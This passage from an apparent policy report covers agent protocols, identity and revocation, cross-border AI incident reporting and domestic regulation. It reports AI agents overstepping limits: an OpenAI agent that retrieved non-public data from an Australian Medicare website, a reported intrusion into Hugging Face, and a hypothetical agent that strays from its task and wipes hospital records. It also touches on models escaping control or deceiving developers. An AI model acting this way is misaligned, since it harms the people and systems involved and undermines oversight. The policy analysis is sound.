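The German agent would probably use a second protocol inside its own company. Before ordering, it might check the stock database through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic created. A program attached to the database lists the operations it offers, such as looking up a part. The agent picks one, sends the part number and gets the answer. According to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), MCP connects AI applications to tools and data, while A2A connects independent agents to one another.

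The Agentic AI Foundation now hosts both MCP and A2A. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after open-source software, set it up in December 2025 with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Anthropic contributed MCP. Google had given A2A to the Linux Foundation earlier, and it moved to the new foundation in August 2026. By then the new foundation had 247 members, including the Chinese company Alibaba, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026).

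The foundation argues that competitors will build on a protocol only if no single company controls it. That seems right, but a body that is neutral between companies can still look as if it favors one country. The three founding contributors are American, and the chair of the governing board, David Nalley, works for Amazon Web Services (Nalley 2026, *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*).

### The Chinese standards and other efforts

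China's seven standards cover overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, agent descriptions, discovery, interaction and tool use. They therefore cover the functions of both MCP and A2A and add a national identity system. Their protocol is called the Agent Interconnection Protocol (AIP). The ministry says that MCP and A2A have not produced a consensus and do not fully meet industry's needs.

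The standards are guidance for now. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, a briefing from Europe's standards office in China, reports that the Chinese standards agency plans to make the identity codes mandatory after trials. Yicai's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) reports that the first 2,000 or so codes were issued in July. It also describes an English translation of the standards, planned Russian and Arabic translations, and efforts to promote the standards in Southeast Asia. In November, Winzheng's *MIIT Notice No. 42* (2026), an article on a Chinese AI news site, reported that the ministry had begun to require identity codes for devices sold with preinstalled agents.

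The US government has chosen to support industry instead of writing a protocol itself. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three lines of work: helping industry develop standards and helping the United States lead in international standards bodies, supporting open-source protocols, and researching agent security and identity. The announcement also gives "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" as an aim.

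Three international bodies have work under way, none of it close to a binding standard:

- At the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, a study group on security is working on digital identities for agents. A Chinese state research institute had already asked another ITU group to take up agent interoperability, in CAICT's *Proposed new work item on Technical Requirements for AI Agent Interoperability* (2025).
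- The W3C Community Group favours decentralised identifiers. A company posts a file with its agent's public key on its own website, and other agents fetch the file to check signatures.
- The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the internet's core protocols, has received many drafts from individuals, which have no official standing. One of them, by Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Framework for AI Agent Networks*, comes from an open-source group, three Chinese telephone carriers and Huawei.

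### Why both sides want a standard but not the same one

The choice of protocol is a coordination problem, because the buyer and the seller both want the order to go through and neither gains by sending messages the other can't read. It is also a distributional conflict, because one side would have to adopt the other's protocol. If the world settled on A2A, Chinese companies that had built to AIP would have to rewrite their software, and the Chinese identity system would lose much of its reach. If it settled on AIP, American companies would have to switch, and foreign agents might need codes from providers that Beijing supervises.

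Both governments are trying to get their preferred standards adopted before the rest of the world commits to any. China has led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to an official quoted in People's Daily's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). SESEC expects China to refine its agent protocols at home and then propose them to the international bodies. The IETF drafts *MACP* (2026) and *IAIP* (2026) show signs of this, as they use terms that also appear in the Chinese standards, such as "agent identity code" and "interconnection service domain". If Krasner's findings on earlier communications networks hold here, bargaining power will decide the outcome more than technical merit.

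The companies are less divided than the governments. Huawei helped draft the Chinese standards, according to Qianlong's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (2026). It has also adopted A2A as the protocol between its phone assistant and the agents inside apps, and Tencent's WeChat is one of the first big apps to connect this way. China also has rival protocols of its own. A group that includes Huawei, Tencent and the state research institute has released a separate "trusted handshake" protocol for agents, according to gmt8press. Huawei seems to be preparing for whichever standard becomes dominant.

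### Gateways instead of a common standard

Agents that use different protocols can still communicate through a gateway, a service that translates messages between two protocols. Connecting every pair of n protocols directly takes n(n − 1)/2 gateways, so five protocols need ten and twenty need 190. If the world settles into two blocs with one protocol each, a single gateway connects them.

A gateway can convert a quantity or a delivery date fairly easily. Proof of identity is harder, because a digital signature covers the exact text of a message. Once the gateway rewrites the bicycle maker's order, the signature no longer matches. The gateway then has to sign the new version itself, and the factory has to trust the gateway instead of the buyer. Traders have long relied on human agents and banks to vouch for strangers, so this could work. But each Chinese identity code belongs to one AI agent,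 and Chinese regulators would have to decide whether a gateway could use its own code on behalf of thousands of foreign buyers.

Drafts at the IETF are still some way from enabling agents to work with one another across borders. Zhou and colleagues describe servers that could relay messages between networks, but leave communication between agents registered in different networks outside their draft's scope. *Agent Gateway Scenario Analysis* (Miao, 2026) directly addresses gateways between domains.

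Gateways that translate well between protocols would also make a common standard less likely. Take the two countries from the earlier example, where a shared standard was worth 3 to the country that preferred it and 2 to the other, and a mismatch was worth nothing. Suppose a gateway lets mismatched countries earn 2.2 each. A country that adopts the other's standard gets only 2, so neither will do it, and an existing agreement would break up because the country using its less preferred standard could gain 0.2 by leaving. If the gateway works badly and a mismatch is worth only 1.8, a country does better by adopting the other's standard than by keeping its own.

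Agents can also do business without an agent protocol, by using websites and email as people do. The German agent could fill in the order form on the factory's online shop or write to its sales office in Chinese. The W3C Community Group regards this as a poor substitute because web pages are designed for people, and software handles structured data more reliably. But it is good enough for many purchases, and Germany and China traded for decades without agents.

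A common protocol mainly saves companies the work of setting up each connection separately. The Agentic AI Foundation says companies had been writing new code for every pair of agents built on different systems. If 200 buyers each dealt with 300 suppliers this way, they would need 60,000 connections. With a common protocol, each of the 500 companies would adapt its software once.

Agents therefore do need international coordination to work with one another, but only in a fairly narrow area. They can't deal with each other directly without some compatible arrangement, but two protocols joined by a good gateway would probably preserve most of the value of direct dealings. The hardest part to replace is a way for each side to check who the other is.

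### Can companies settle this without governments?

Companies have largely agreed on a format for messages between AI agents and, like ASML and TSMC, needed governments only to not interfere. IBM merged its own agent communication protocol into A2A in August 2025 without any government telling it to. Google, Microsoft and Amazon compete fiercely in cloud computing, yet all three let customers run A2A agents.

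History also gives some reason to doubt that governments would do better. In ITU's *Why standards are key to agentic AI security and digital IDs*, Arnaud Taddei, the chair of the security group, compares the task ahead with the Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) model of four decades ago. Governments backed the OSI protocols in the 1980s, and the American government required its agencies to buy compatible equipment. The simpler internet protocols, which researchers had built with American military funding, still displaced most of the OSI protocols.

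Companies can't settle everything themselves, because a dominant one may refuse to connect its rivals, as Marconi's did in the early days of radio, and none can override the law. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, distinguish technical interoperability, where systems connect, from regulatory interoperability, where countries' rules overlap and are consistent. The second can fail even when the first works. For example, if China makes its identity codes compulsory, a German agent without one may be unable to operate there even if it implements the protocol correctly. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, argue that the European Union, the United States and China are developing fundamentally incompatible frameworks for governing AI, and that some of the conflicts over machine identity can't be reconciled.

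Companies can probably agree on the format of an order, but governments may have to agree on whose proof of identity counts. One option is mutual recognition, in which China would accept identities issued under German rules and Germany would accept Chinese ones. China presented an initiative on collaboration between agents at the World AI Conference in July 2026 (Chen, 2026, *China pushes AI agent interoperability and space computing at WAIC 2026*). According to *China Is Writing the Rules for Global AI Agent Interoperability* (Nair, 2026), the initiative covers mutual recognition of digital identities but is not binding. Governments could also use negotiations over identity to add a safety rule.

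### Safety functions that could travel with the messages

The idea of building safety into the systems that connect agents predates most of these standards. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues (2025) proposed shared protocols and systems outside the agents that would attribute actions to particular agents and the people behind them, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm. They expected such infrastructure to become as indispensable to agents as HTTPS, which secures connections to websites, is to the internet.

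#### Identity

If an agent sends fake orders to 500 factories, a verified identity lets the factories find the company responsible. Sellers want verified identities anyway, because they need to know who will pay. Delegation makes it harder to trace responsibility. The bicycle maker's agent might hire a freight company's agent, which hires a third agent to fill in the customs forms. Kurtz and Krawiecka warn that agents pass instructions and credentials along such chains with little verification, and that companies rarely settle who is accountable for the result. If the third agent gives customs false information, the first agent's identity code is not much help unless every handover left a record.

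An identity can also carry other facts about an agent. Zhou and colleagues suggest attaching credentials from third parties. In their example, a search for an agent that analyses medical images requires the agent to have a medical qualification. A buyer could require a certificate of safety testing in the same way. This may be the most direct way to use an agent protocol to promote the safety of the underlying frontier model, provided that somebody competent issues the certificates and both countries accept them.

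#### Revocation

The Chinese standards let a registration provider suspend, restore or permanently revoke an agent's identity. An agent that loses its identity code can no longer authenticate itself, so compliant agents will refuse to deal with it. Their refusal enforces the provider's decision without an inspector having to visit the owner.

Revocation works only as fast as other agents learn of it. If they check an agent's status once a day, an agent that places an order every minute can place up to 1,440 more after losing its code. Checking before every order closes this gap, but trade then stops whenever the status service is down. Revocation also depends on the provider that issued the code. If the Ningbo agent cheats German customers, a German regulator can't revoke its Chinese code and has to ask the Chinese provider to act. Any treaty on recognising identities would also need a rule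 on recognising revocations.

#### Activity records

Investigators need to reconstruct what an agent did, especially when several agents contributed to a harm that none of them caused alone. Each side can keep its own signed copy of the messages, which makes later changes easy to detect, or a server between them can keep the record. In the design by Zhou and colleagues, messages may pass through a communication server that can block an agent based on its identity and help others monitor or audit what it sends. China intends to develop standards for auditing agents next, according to SESEC, but it is unclear whether they will be compulsory.

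#### A contact for reporting harm

An agent card could include a complaints address that a person checks. If the German agent started flooding a hospital's booking system with requests, the hospital could reach the company within minutes instead of trying to work out who owned the agent. Domain name registrars already have to publish a similar contact for abuse reports. Adding the field would cost almost nothing, though the protocol couldn't guarantee a reply.

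#### Which of these would hold without enforcement

Traders will check identities and keep records of orders to protect themselves, but they have much less reason to enforce a rule that protects somebody else. Suppose the protocol required agents to refuse sales of certain dangerous chemicals to buyers without a licence. The seller and an unlicensed buyer would both gain by skipping the check, and neither would report the other. Sharing a protocol does not remove this incentive to cheat, so enforcing the rule requires an outside party who can see the transaction and cut off offenders. A gateway between two blocs would be a convenient place to do this, because all protocol traffic between them would pass through it.

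### Surveillance, state control and agents that stay outside

If a system can trace every agent, it can also trace the customers those agents act for. If the bicycle maker uses one identity for all its purchases, whoever runs the registry or the relay server may be able to work out its suppliers, its prices and perhaps its next product. The record would be more intimate for a private person whose agent makes medical appointments and buys books. The W3C Community Group therefore recommends that users hold separate identities for different purposes and replace them periodically. This conflicts with the Chinese rule of one traceable code for each agent. A compromise would let trading partners see only a temporary name, which the issuer could link to a real person if a court ordered it. This would not protect people from a government that controls both the issuer and the courts.

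Control over identity also brings the power to exclude. The authority that revokes a fraudulent agent's code could also revoke the code of a newspaper's agent or a foreign competitor's. Mandatory codes would give registration providers control over European companies' access to the Chinese market. Decentralised identifiers avoid this by letting each company vouch for its own agents through its website. Drake (2026), in *Agent Identity Registry System*, proposes a federation of registries as a middle course. Both approaches make it harder for censors to exclude agents, and probably for safety regulators as well. Revoking a fraudster's identity achieves little if the fraudster can get a new one by buying another domain name for a few euros.

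The main limit on these safety functions is that harmful agents may never use the protocol. An agent that sends scam emails or breaks into computers does not present a signed card. It may also carry someone else's credentials. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe how Silk Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, hacking groups that the United States links to the Chinese state, have exploited poorly guarded machine credentials for espionage. A threat of exclusion works only on agents whose owners want to deal openly with other agents. It would become stronger if most sellers and banks stopped serving agents without valid identities, but an agent that can pass for a human customer could still use ordinary websites. The threat also has no effect on a company that runs a dangerous model entirely within its own data centre, because that model does not depend on access to foreign agents.

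## Sharing reports of AI incidents across borders

When an agent does damage abroad, the people affected may depend on its developer to tell them what happened. On 19 June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was running internally got into an Australian government website for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved non-public data. Australia found out in September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages that the government presented to parliament.

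OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after looking back through billions of test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours. OpenAI had taken up to 54 days to learn of the incident and another 29 to tell Australia, and the news took nine more to reach the prime minister's office. A direct line between governments could have shortened the last two delays, but only if OpenAI had been willing to report sooner. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, so the delay probably did little harm, but it would have mattered much more if the agent had still been active.

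### Three activities under one name

People use "incident sharing" for activities that depend on other countries to very different degrees. A national duty to report requires no international cooperation. If Australia requires AI companies to report serious failures, its regulators can learn from the reports even if no other country has such a law.

A shared incident database becomes more useful as more countries join. Suppose a type of failure happens about once a year in each country, and analysts need five cases to recognise the pattern. One country alone would need about five years, while ten countries sharing cases would need about six months. A country that leaves the pool learns more slowly but keeps its own reports, so coordination is useful but not necessary.

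Of the three activities, only urgent warnings between governments clearly need international coordination to work, because one government must send the warning and another must receive it. Just two countries need to take part, each with an agreed contact who will answer at night. A company can also warn a foreign government directly, as OpenAI did, but the warning can be missed if the company doesn't know whom to contact, as the unread email shows.

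### An agent that does damage in France and Singapore

Suppose a company in San Francisco sells an AI agent worldwide. On Monday 1 March 2027, the company discovers that the agent strayed from a customer's task and wiped records at a hospital in Lyon and a shipping company in Singapore. Repairs will cost $30 million, and nobody has been hurt.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The definition is narrow. It covers loss of control of a model, or tampering with its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), only if someone is killed or injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than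 $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test of that behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An incident that caused $30 million in damage but no injuries would probably fit none of these categories, so the developer would not have to report it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It has almost the same definition but a 72-hour deadline, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Reports go to the state's Department of Financial Services, which may accept compliance with federal reporting rules instead, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The wiped records would probably go unreported in New York too.

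Now suppose a patient in Lyon dies because doctors can't see her records. Loss of control has caused a death, so both state laws apply. The company must report to New York by Thursday 4 March and to California by 16 March. If anyone else is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, both laws cut the deadline to 24 hours.

The European Union's rules cover more incidents. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models on the European market to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". Companies that signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI have also accepted fixed deadlines, counted from when they learn that their model was involved. An attack on a hospital's computers would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody was hurt, so the AI Office should receive a report by Saturday 6 March.

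| Rules | Who receives the report | Normal deadline | Other deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York, RAISE Act | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| EU, AI Act | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | None |
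| EU, Code of Practice | The same | 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment | 10 days for a death, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Once these rules take effect, providers will have to report incidents to the authorities of the member state where they happened, normally within 15 days. It is less clear how far the European duties apply when a company has never put a model on the market, a question raised by the Medicare case, where the agent was internal.

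None of these laws ensures that a report reaches Singapore. California may share reports with its governor, legislature and other state agencies and with the federal government, but its law does not list foreign governments as recipients. The federal government could tell Singapore or France, but neither state law requires it to. The AI Office may involve French authorities but has no duty to warn a country outside the EU. Singapore has mostly relied on voluntary frameworks for AI and has no equivalent deadline for foreign developers. According to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, New York's form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model, but not which countries were affected.

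European data protection law would also require the hospital to report the loss of patients' records to the French regulator, normally within 72 hours. But the hospital can report only that somebody wiped its files. The developer has the agent's logs but may not know about the patient. Someone has to combine the two accounts, and in the case of the shipping company in Singapore, no law assigns that job to anyone.

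Australia may also make incident reporting mandatory. On 10 November 2026 its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare incident. One of them, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents among other things. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), a Reuters report, goes further and presents mandatory reporting as settled. Such a law could reach American companies that do business in Australia. But if each country had its own law, a developer whose agent caused trouble in thirty countries might have to file thirty reports, each with its own deadline.

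### What governments arranged in 2026

#### The alert channel between the United States and China

US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each government would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent described the system as a means of communication, not a treaty. The US kept chip export controls out of the talks, although Beijing had consistently wanted to reopen discussion of them.

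Six days later, after President Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced that they had agreed to set up a channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to a wider dialogue on AI, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November, Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

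The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November added little on alerts, at least in public. Bessent's account, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), was about keeping humans involved in major military decisions. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global AI rules there, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Neither government has published who staffs the channel, which incidents qualify or what the recipient of an alert should do.

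Reporting thresholds matter because an accident can look like an attack. If an American AI agent under test got into a Chinese port's computers, Chinese security staff would see an intrusion from American servers and might reasonably suspect an American spy agency. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, which leaves room for this kind of mistake (summarised in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar danger with nuclear weapons, and in 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate one.

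Here Washington has a selfish reason to speak up, because if it says nothing about the port, it risks retaliation for something it never ordered. Rivals are therefore more likely to share warnings like this without enforcement than to make most other kinds of disclosure, provided the recipient believes them. But a government that had deliberately attacked the port could also call it an accident. Beijing would want proof, such as the developer's logs, and might learn from them what an unreleased American model can do.

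Someone must also be able to assess an alert when it arrives. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up, an endorsement by leaders yields "a channel rather than a process". The first official AI meeting between the American and Chinese governments, in Geneva in 2024, offers some support for this. Brookings, an American think tank, calls it a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy worries that strategic competition will overshadow the new dialogue. But it also sees a reason to keep talking in the incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly got into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face.

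#### The Paris Declaration

Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

The third of the declaration's three main commitments is to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". The signatories call rapid alerts essential and want them to build on existing arrangements for cybersecurity incidents. Companies and governments would share information, among themselves and with each other, about serious cyber incidents, failures to control AI and early signs of serious harm.

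The declaration's text is much weaker than its headline. The signatories only "recognize the value" of aligning how they classify incidents, sharing timely information, and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The declaration has no deadline, list of contacts or penalty. In the example above, France has signed it, but Singapore and the United States have not. If the developer were OpenAI, French officials could cite OpenAI's signature, but they would have no right to an answer.

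#### Singapore's pilot and the OECD's form

On 28 October, at an online meeting of leaders hosted by Finland and Norway, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot for sharing reports of AI incidents across borders. According to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026), the pilot would collect reports of serious failures from governments, businesses and other users of AI, because much of the current information comes from developers. It would also cover near misses, in which no harm occurs. Wong took the idea from aviation, where reviewing near misses has helped improve safety.

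Participants would first agree on incident categories and which details to record, then look for secure ways to exchange reports. They would decide later whether a larger arrangement was workable. Finland and Norway promised further talks among experts but gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has already done part of the first step. Its *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, such as the system's purpose, who was harmed and how severely. The OECD also separates incidents, in which AI leads to harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could. The wiped hospital records would be an incident. If the shipping company had stopped the same agent in time, its report would describe a hazard.

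Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* reports that the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, put coordinated transparency and incident reporting among the most important safety infrastructure to develop now. The framework sets no deadlines and doesn't require anyone to report. If France and Singapore both filed reports of the same failure, an analyst in Tokyo could find them with one search.

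### Who gains by keeping quiet

Choosing a common form for incident reports is close to a coordination problem. Each country wants to be able to read the others' reports, and a country that invents its own categories makes the shared reports less useful to itself. Countries mostly disagree about whose form to adopt, and switching forms takes little work compared with replacing an agent protocol.

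Disclosure, by contrast, is a cooperation problem. Suppose ten developers each have one serious near miss a year. Reporting it costs a developer $3 million in legal fees and lost customers, and saves each of the other nine $1 million because they can fix the same weakness. If all ten report, each gains $9 million from the others' reports and pays $3 million for its own, so it ends up $6 million ahead. But a developer that keeps quiet while the others report gains the full $9 million. Each developer does better by keeping quiet whatever the others do, but if they all keep quiet, nobody gains anything.

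Reporting an incident to a foreign government can create legal risk for a company. Bot Mutiny describes how, after OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach, the government's review asked for options for a criminal offence of failing to prevent such incidents. A company's lawyers could conclude that telling a foreign government invites prosecution, or that disclosure is safer because a breach that emerges later looks worse if the company has hidden it.

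Governments also have reasons to withhold reports. A report may reveal that a country's developers have a stronger model than rivals had assumed, or that its hospitals use insecure software. Even the victim may want to delay disclosure. Information Age found messages in which Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

### Comparisons with nuclear accidents and software flaws

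#### Fallout that neighbours can measure

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union did not tell other countries. Two days later, radiation alarms went off at a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away. Moscow admitted the accident that evening. In September, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which came into force a month later.

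Under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, a member country must notify others "forthwith" if an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect their safety. It must say what happened, when and exactly where, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It must then supply details that help others protect themselves, such as weather conditions and the likely path of the fallout. Every member names a contact, and the agency keeps its own contact point open day and night. A government can mark information as confidential. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary, presumably because the nuclear powers would not have accepted a duty to report them.

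Most of this could carry over to AI, including the exemption for military systems. But governments might have less reason to report AI incidents than the nuclear accidents the convention covers. Other countries can measure fallout and would probably detect a large hidden release within days, so a government gives up little by reporting it first.

Even when other countries detect a radiation release, the country responsible may not report it. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. No country reported a release, and Russia denied responsibility, although scientists later traced the cloud to the southern Urals. Nobody suffered serious harm, and the convention has no penalty for failing to report. AI incidents are likely to resemble the ruthenium cloud more than Chernobyl, because a victim can often tell that someone has broken into its systems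 but not whose model was involved.

#### Flaws that governments want to keep

Software engineers have shared reports of security flaws internationally for decades. Since 1999, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme has given each known flaw a number, so that a bank in Brazil and a software maker in Finland know they mean the same one. Like a telephone numbering plan, the system is a coordination success, and it spread without a treaty.

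A spy agency has a reason not to report a software flaw, since it can use the flaw until someone fixes it. The US National Security Agency kept one in Microsoft Windows to itself for years. After it leaked, the WannaCry attack of 2017 used it to shut down computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. Since September 2021, Chinese law has required companies to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, and has barred people from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

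Late that year, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that much of the internet relied on, and told the American foundation that maintains it, as security researchers everywhere recommend. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because the company had not told it promptly.

These habits matter for AI because a report that an agent has broken into a system often also describes a flaw in that system. OpenAI's email to Services Australia described a weakness that anyone could have exploited until the agency fixed it. Such reports are the most urgent to deliver, but governments and companies also have the most reason to guard them.

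### Making it safer to report

The simplest remedy is to keep reports confidential. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, according to the text posted by the law firm Sidley. The exemption keeps a company's report from competitors and plaintiffs, but also from the shipping company in Singapore. It would be better to split the report in two. Affected countries would get a short notice within hours, listing the systems at risk, how to block the agent and whom to call. A fuller account would follow under tighter control. The American researcher Kyle Chan has similarly suggested that China and the United States begin by exchanging limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive (EconoTimes).

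A law can go further by stopping plaintiffs and prosecutors from using the report itself as evidence, while leaving them free to prove their case by other means. The hospital could still sue over its wiped records. If the law also excused the conduct, a careless company could gain immunity just by reporting promptly. Countries would have to agree on this protection for it to apply across borders, since a California law would not bind a French judge.

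Companies and governments may also prefer to report to someone who is neither a rival nor a prosecutor. Security researchers who don't trust a software maker, or can't get it to respond, can report flaws to the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled such reports since 1988. A similar body for AI could remove names from reports before sharing the lessons. It would need money that no single government controls. The CVE programme, which catalogues software flaws, nearly lost its American funding in April 2025, and the EU opened its own database the next month. Finding a body that the American and Chinese governments would both trust is harder than funding one. Singapore is a possible host, but its membership of the American-led Pax Silica group could make China wary.

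The threat of losing access to the pool can also hold members to their promise. Suppose the ten developers agree to exclude for a year any member they catch hiding a near miss. Hiding saves $3 million but risks losing $9 million worth of other members' reports, so it pays only if the chance of being caught is below one in three. If confidentiality and legal protection cut the cost of reporting to $1 million, hiding pays only if that chance is below one in nine. This is a small case of piggybacking, with the pool as the host arrangement and full disclosure as the rule. The threat works on members that want the information, but less well on a leading developer that has little to learn from the others.

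The chance that a company is caught hiding an incident depends largely on people inside it, since outsiders rarely see near misses. The Paris Declaration commits participating governments to offer employees confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks without retaliation. This commitment may do more for international reporting than the declaration's paragraph on alerts, because a government can set up such a channel by itself.

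### Deciding beforehand how to respond

A warning helps only if the recipient can act on it. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect what everyone should do when prevention fails. For example, the policies require a company to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of capability, but include much less about how other companies, cloud providers and governments should respond if the model escapes control anyway. These parties would be discussing their response for the first time during the crisis.

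Mengesha attributes the gap to incentives like those that discourage reporting in the near-miss example. Preparing for failure benefits many people a little, while the burden falls on whoever has to slow down or keep staff on standby. Uncertainty makes this problem worse. In climate cooperation experiments that Mengesha cites, players stopped contributing when they didn't know where the threshold for catastrophe lay, even though they understood the stakes and preferred the cooperative outcome.

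Other fields have found partial solutions. The IAEA has a standard scale for nuclear events, which helps countries avoid arguing over terms in an emergency. The World Health Organization's rules require governments to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. Mengesha concedes that AI incidents are harder to sort into such categories. A hacking incident could spread to the safety systems of a biology laboratory, and a model might copy itself out of a company's computers but do nothing obviously dangerous.

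The paper proposes a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would write scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan listing what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. In the example of the hospital and the shipping company, the developer might plan to shut the agent down worldwide within an hour, while a cloud provider might plan to wait for a court order. The authority could find that conflict before an incident. To discourage empty promises, companies could post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act as planned.

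The proposal has a practical advantage over incident reports, because planning for a hypothetical event requires no admission of fault and gives a plaintiff little to use. Mengesha thinks transparency may improve coordination substantially even without legal commitments. That seems plausible for companies and agencies that already deal with one another, but more doubtful for rival governments. If a country discloses when it would disconnect its networks or cut off a foreign model, an adversary learns how far it can go without provoking a response. Governments would probably file vague plans for the most dangerous scenarios, and a US–China registry might have to start with accidents that neither side could exploit.

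## Training, testing and releasing models: what one country can do alone

Once a developer has its chips, it can train, test and release a frontier model without help from any other country. Its government can regulate all of this without a treaty, and several governments already do. It is harder to say whether such laws protect anyone when other countries have weaker ones.

### What a country can do with its own developers

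Suppose a company in Texas owns 100,000 accelerators, each performing about 400 trillion operations a second in practice. Together they would take about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which California's frontier AI law starts to apply. The training run would still finish if every foreign government stopped cooperating on the first day.

Testing a model before release takes the model, some computers and people who know what to look for. Testers might ask it how to make a pathogen, try to get around its safeguards, or have it try to break into a practice network. The company can run these tests itself, and an American government institute can repeat them. Foreign testers might notice something the Americans missed, but the tests can go ahead without them.

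A government can also require developers to get a licence from a regulator before releasing a model, or send auditors to check whether they follow their own safety plans. The domestic part of Belfield's plan includes this kind of pre-approval, along with reports on data centre use.

Liability law makes developers pay for harm they cause. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to apply a new product liability directive that covers software. A patient hurt by a faulty AI system won't have to prove that its maker was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the injury. If the maker is outside the EU, the patient can often claim from the importer instead. EU countries need foreign help mainly when the company has neither assets nor an importer in the EU, because a foreign court then has to enforce the judgment.

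A developer can also protect its model weights from theft without foreign help. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A thief could copy it in a little over two hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the developer limits all outgoing traffic from the computers that hold the weights to a hundredth of that speed, copying takes more than nine days, which gives the developer much longer to notice.

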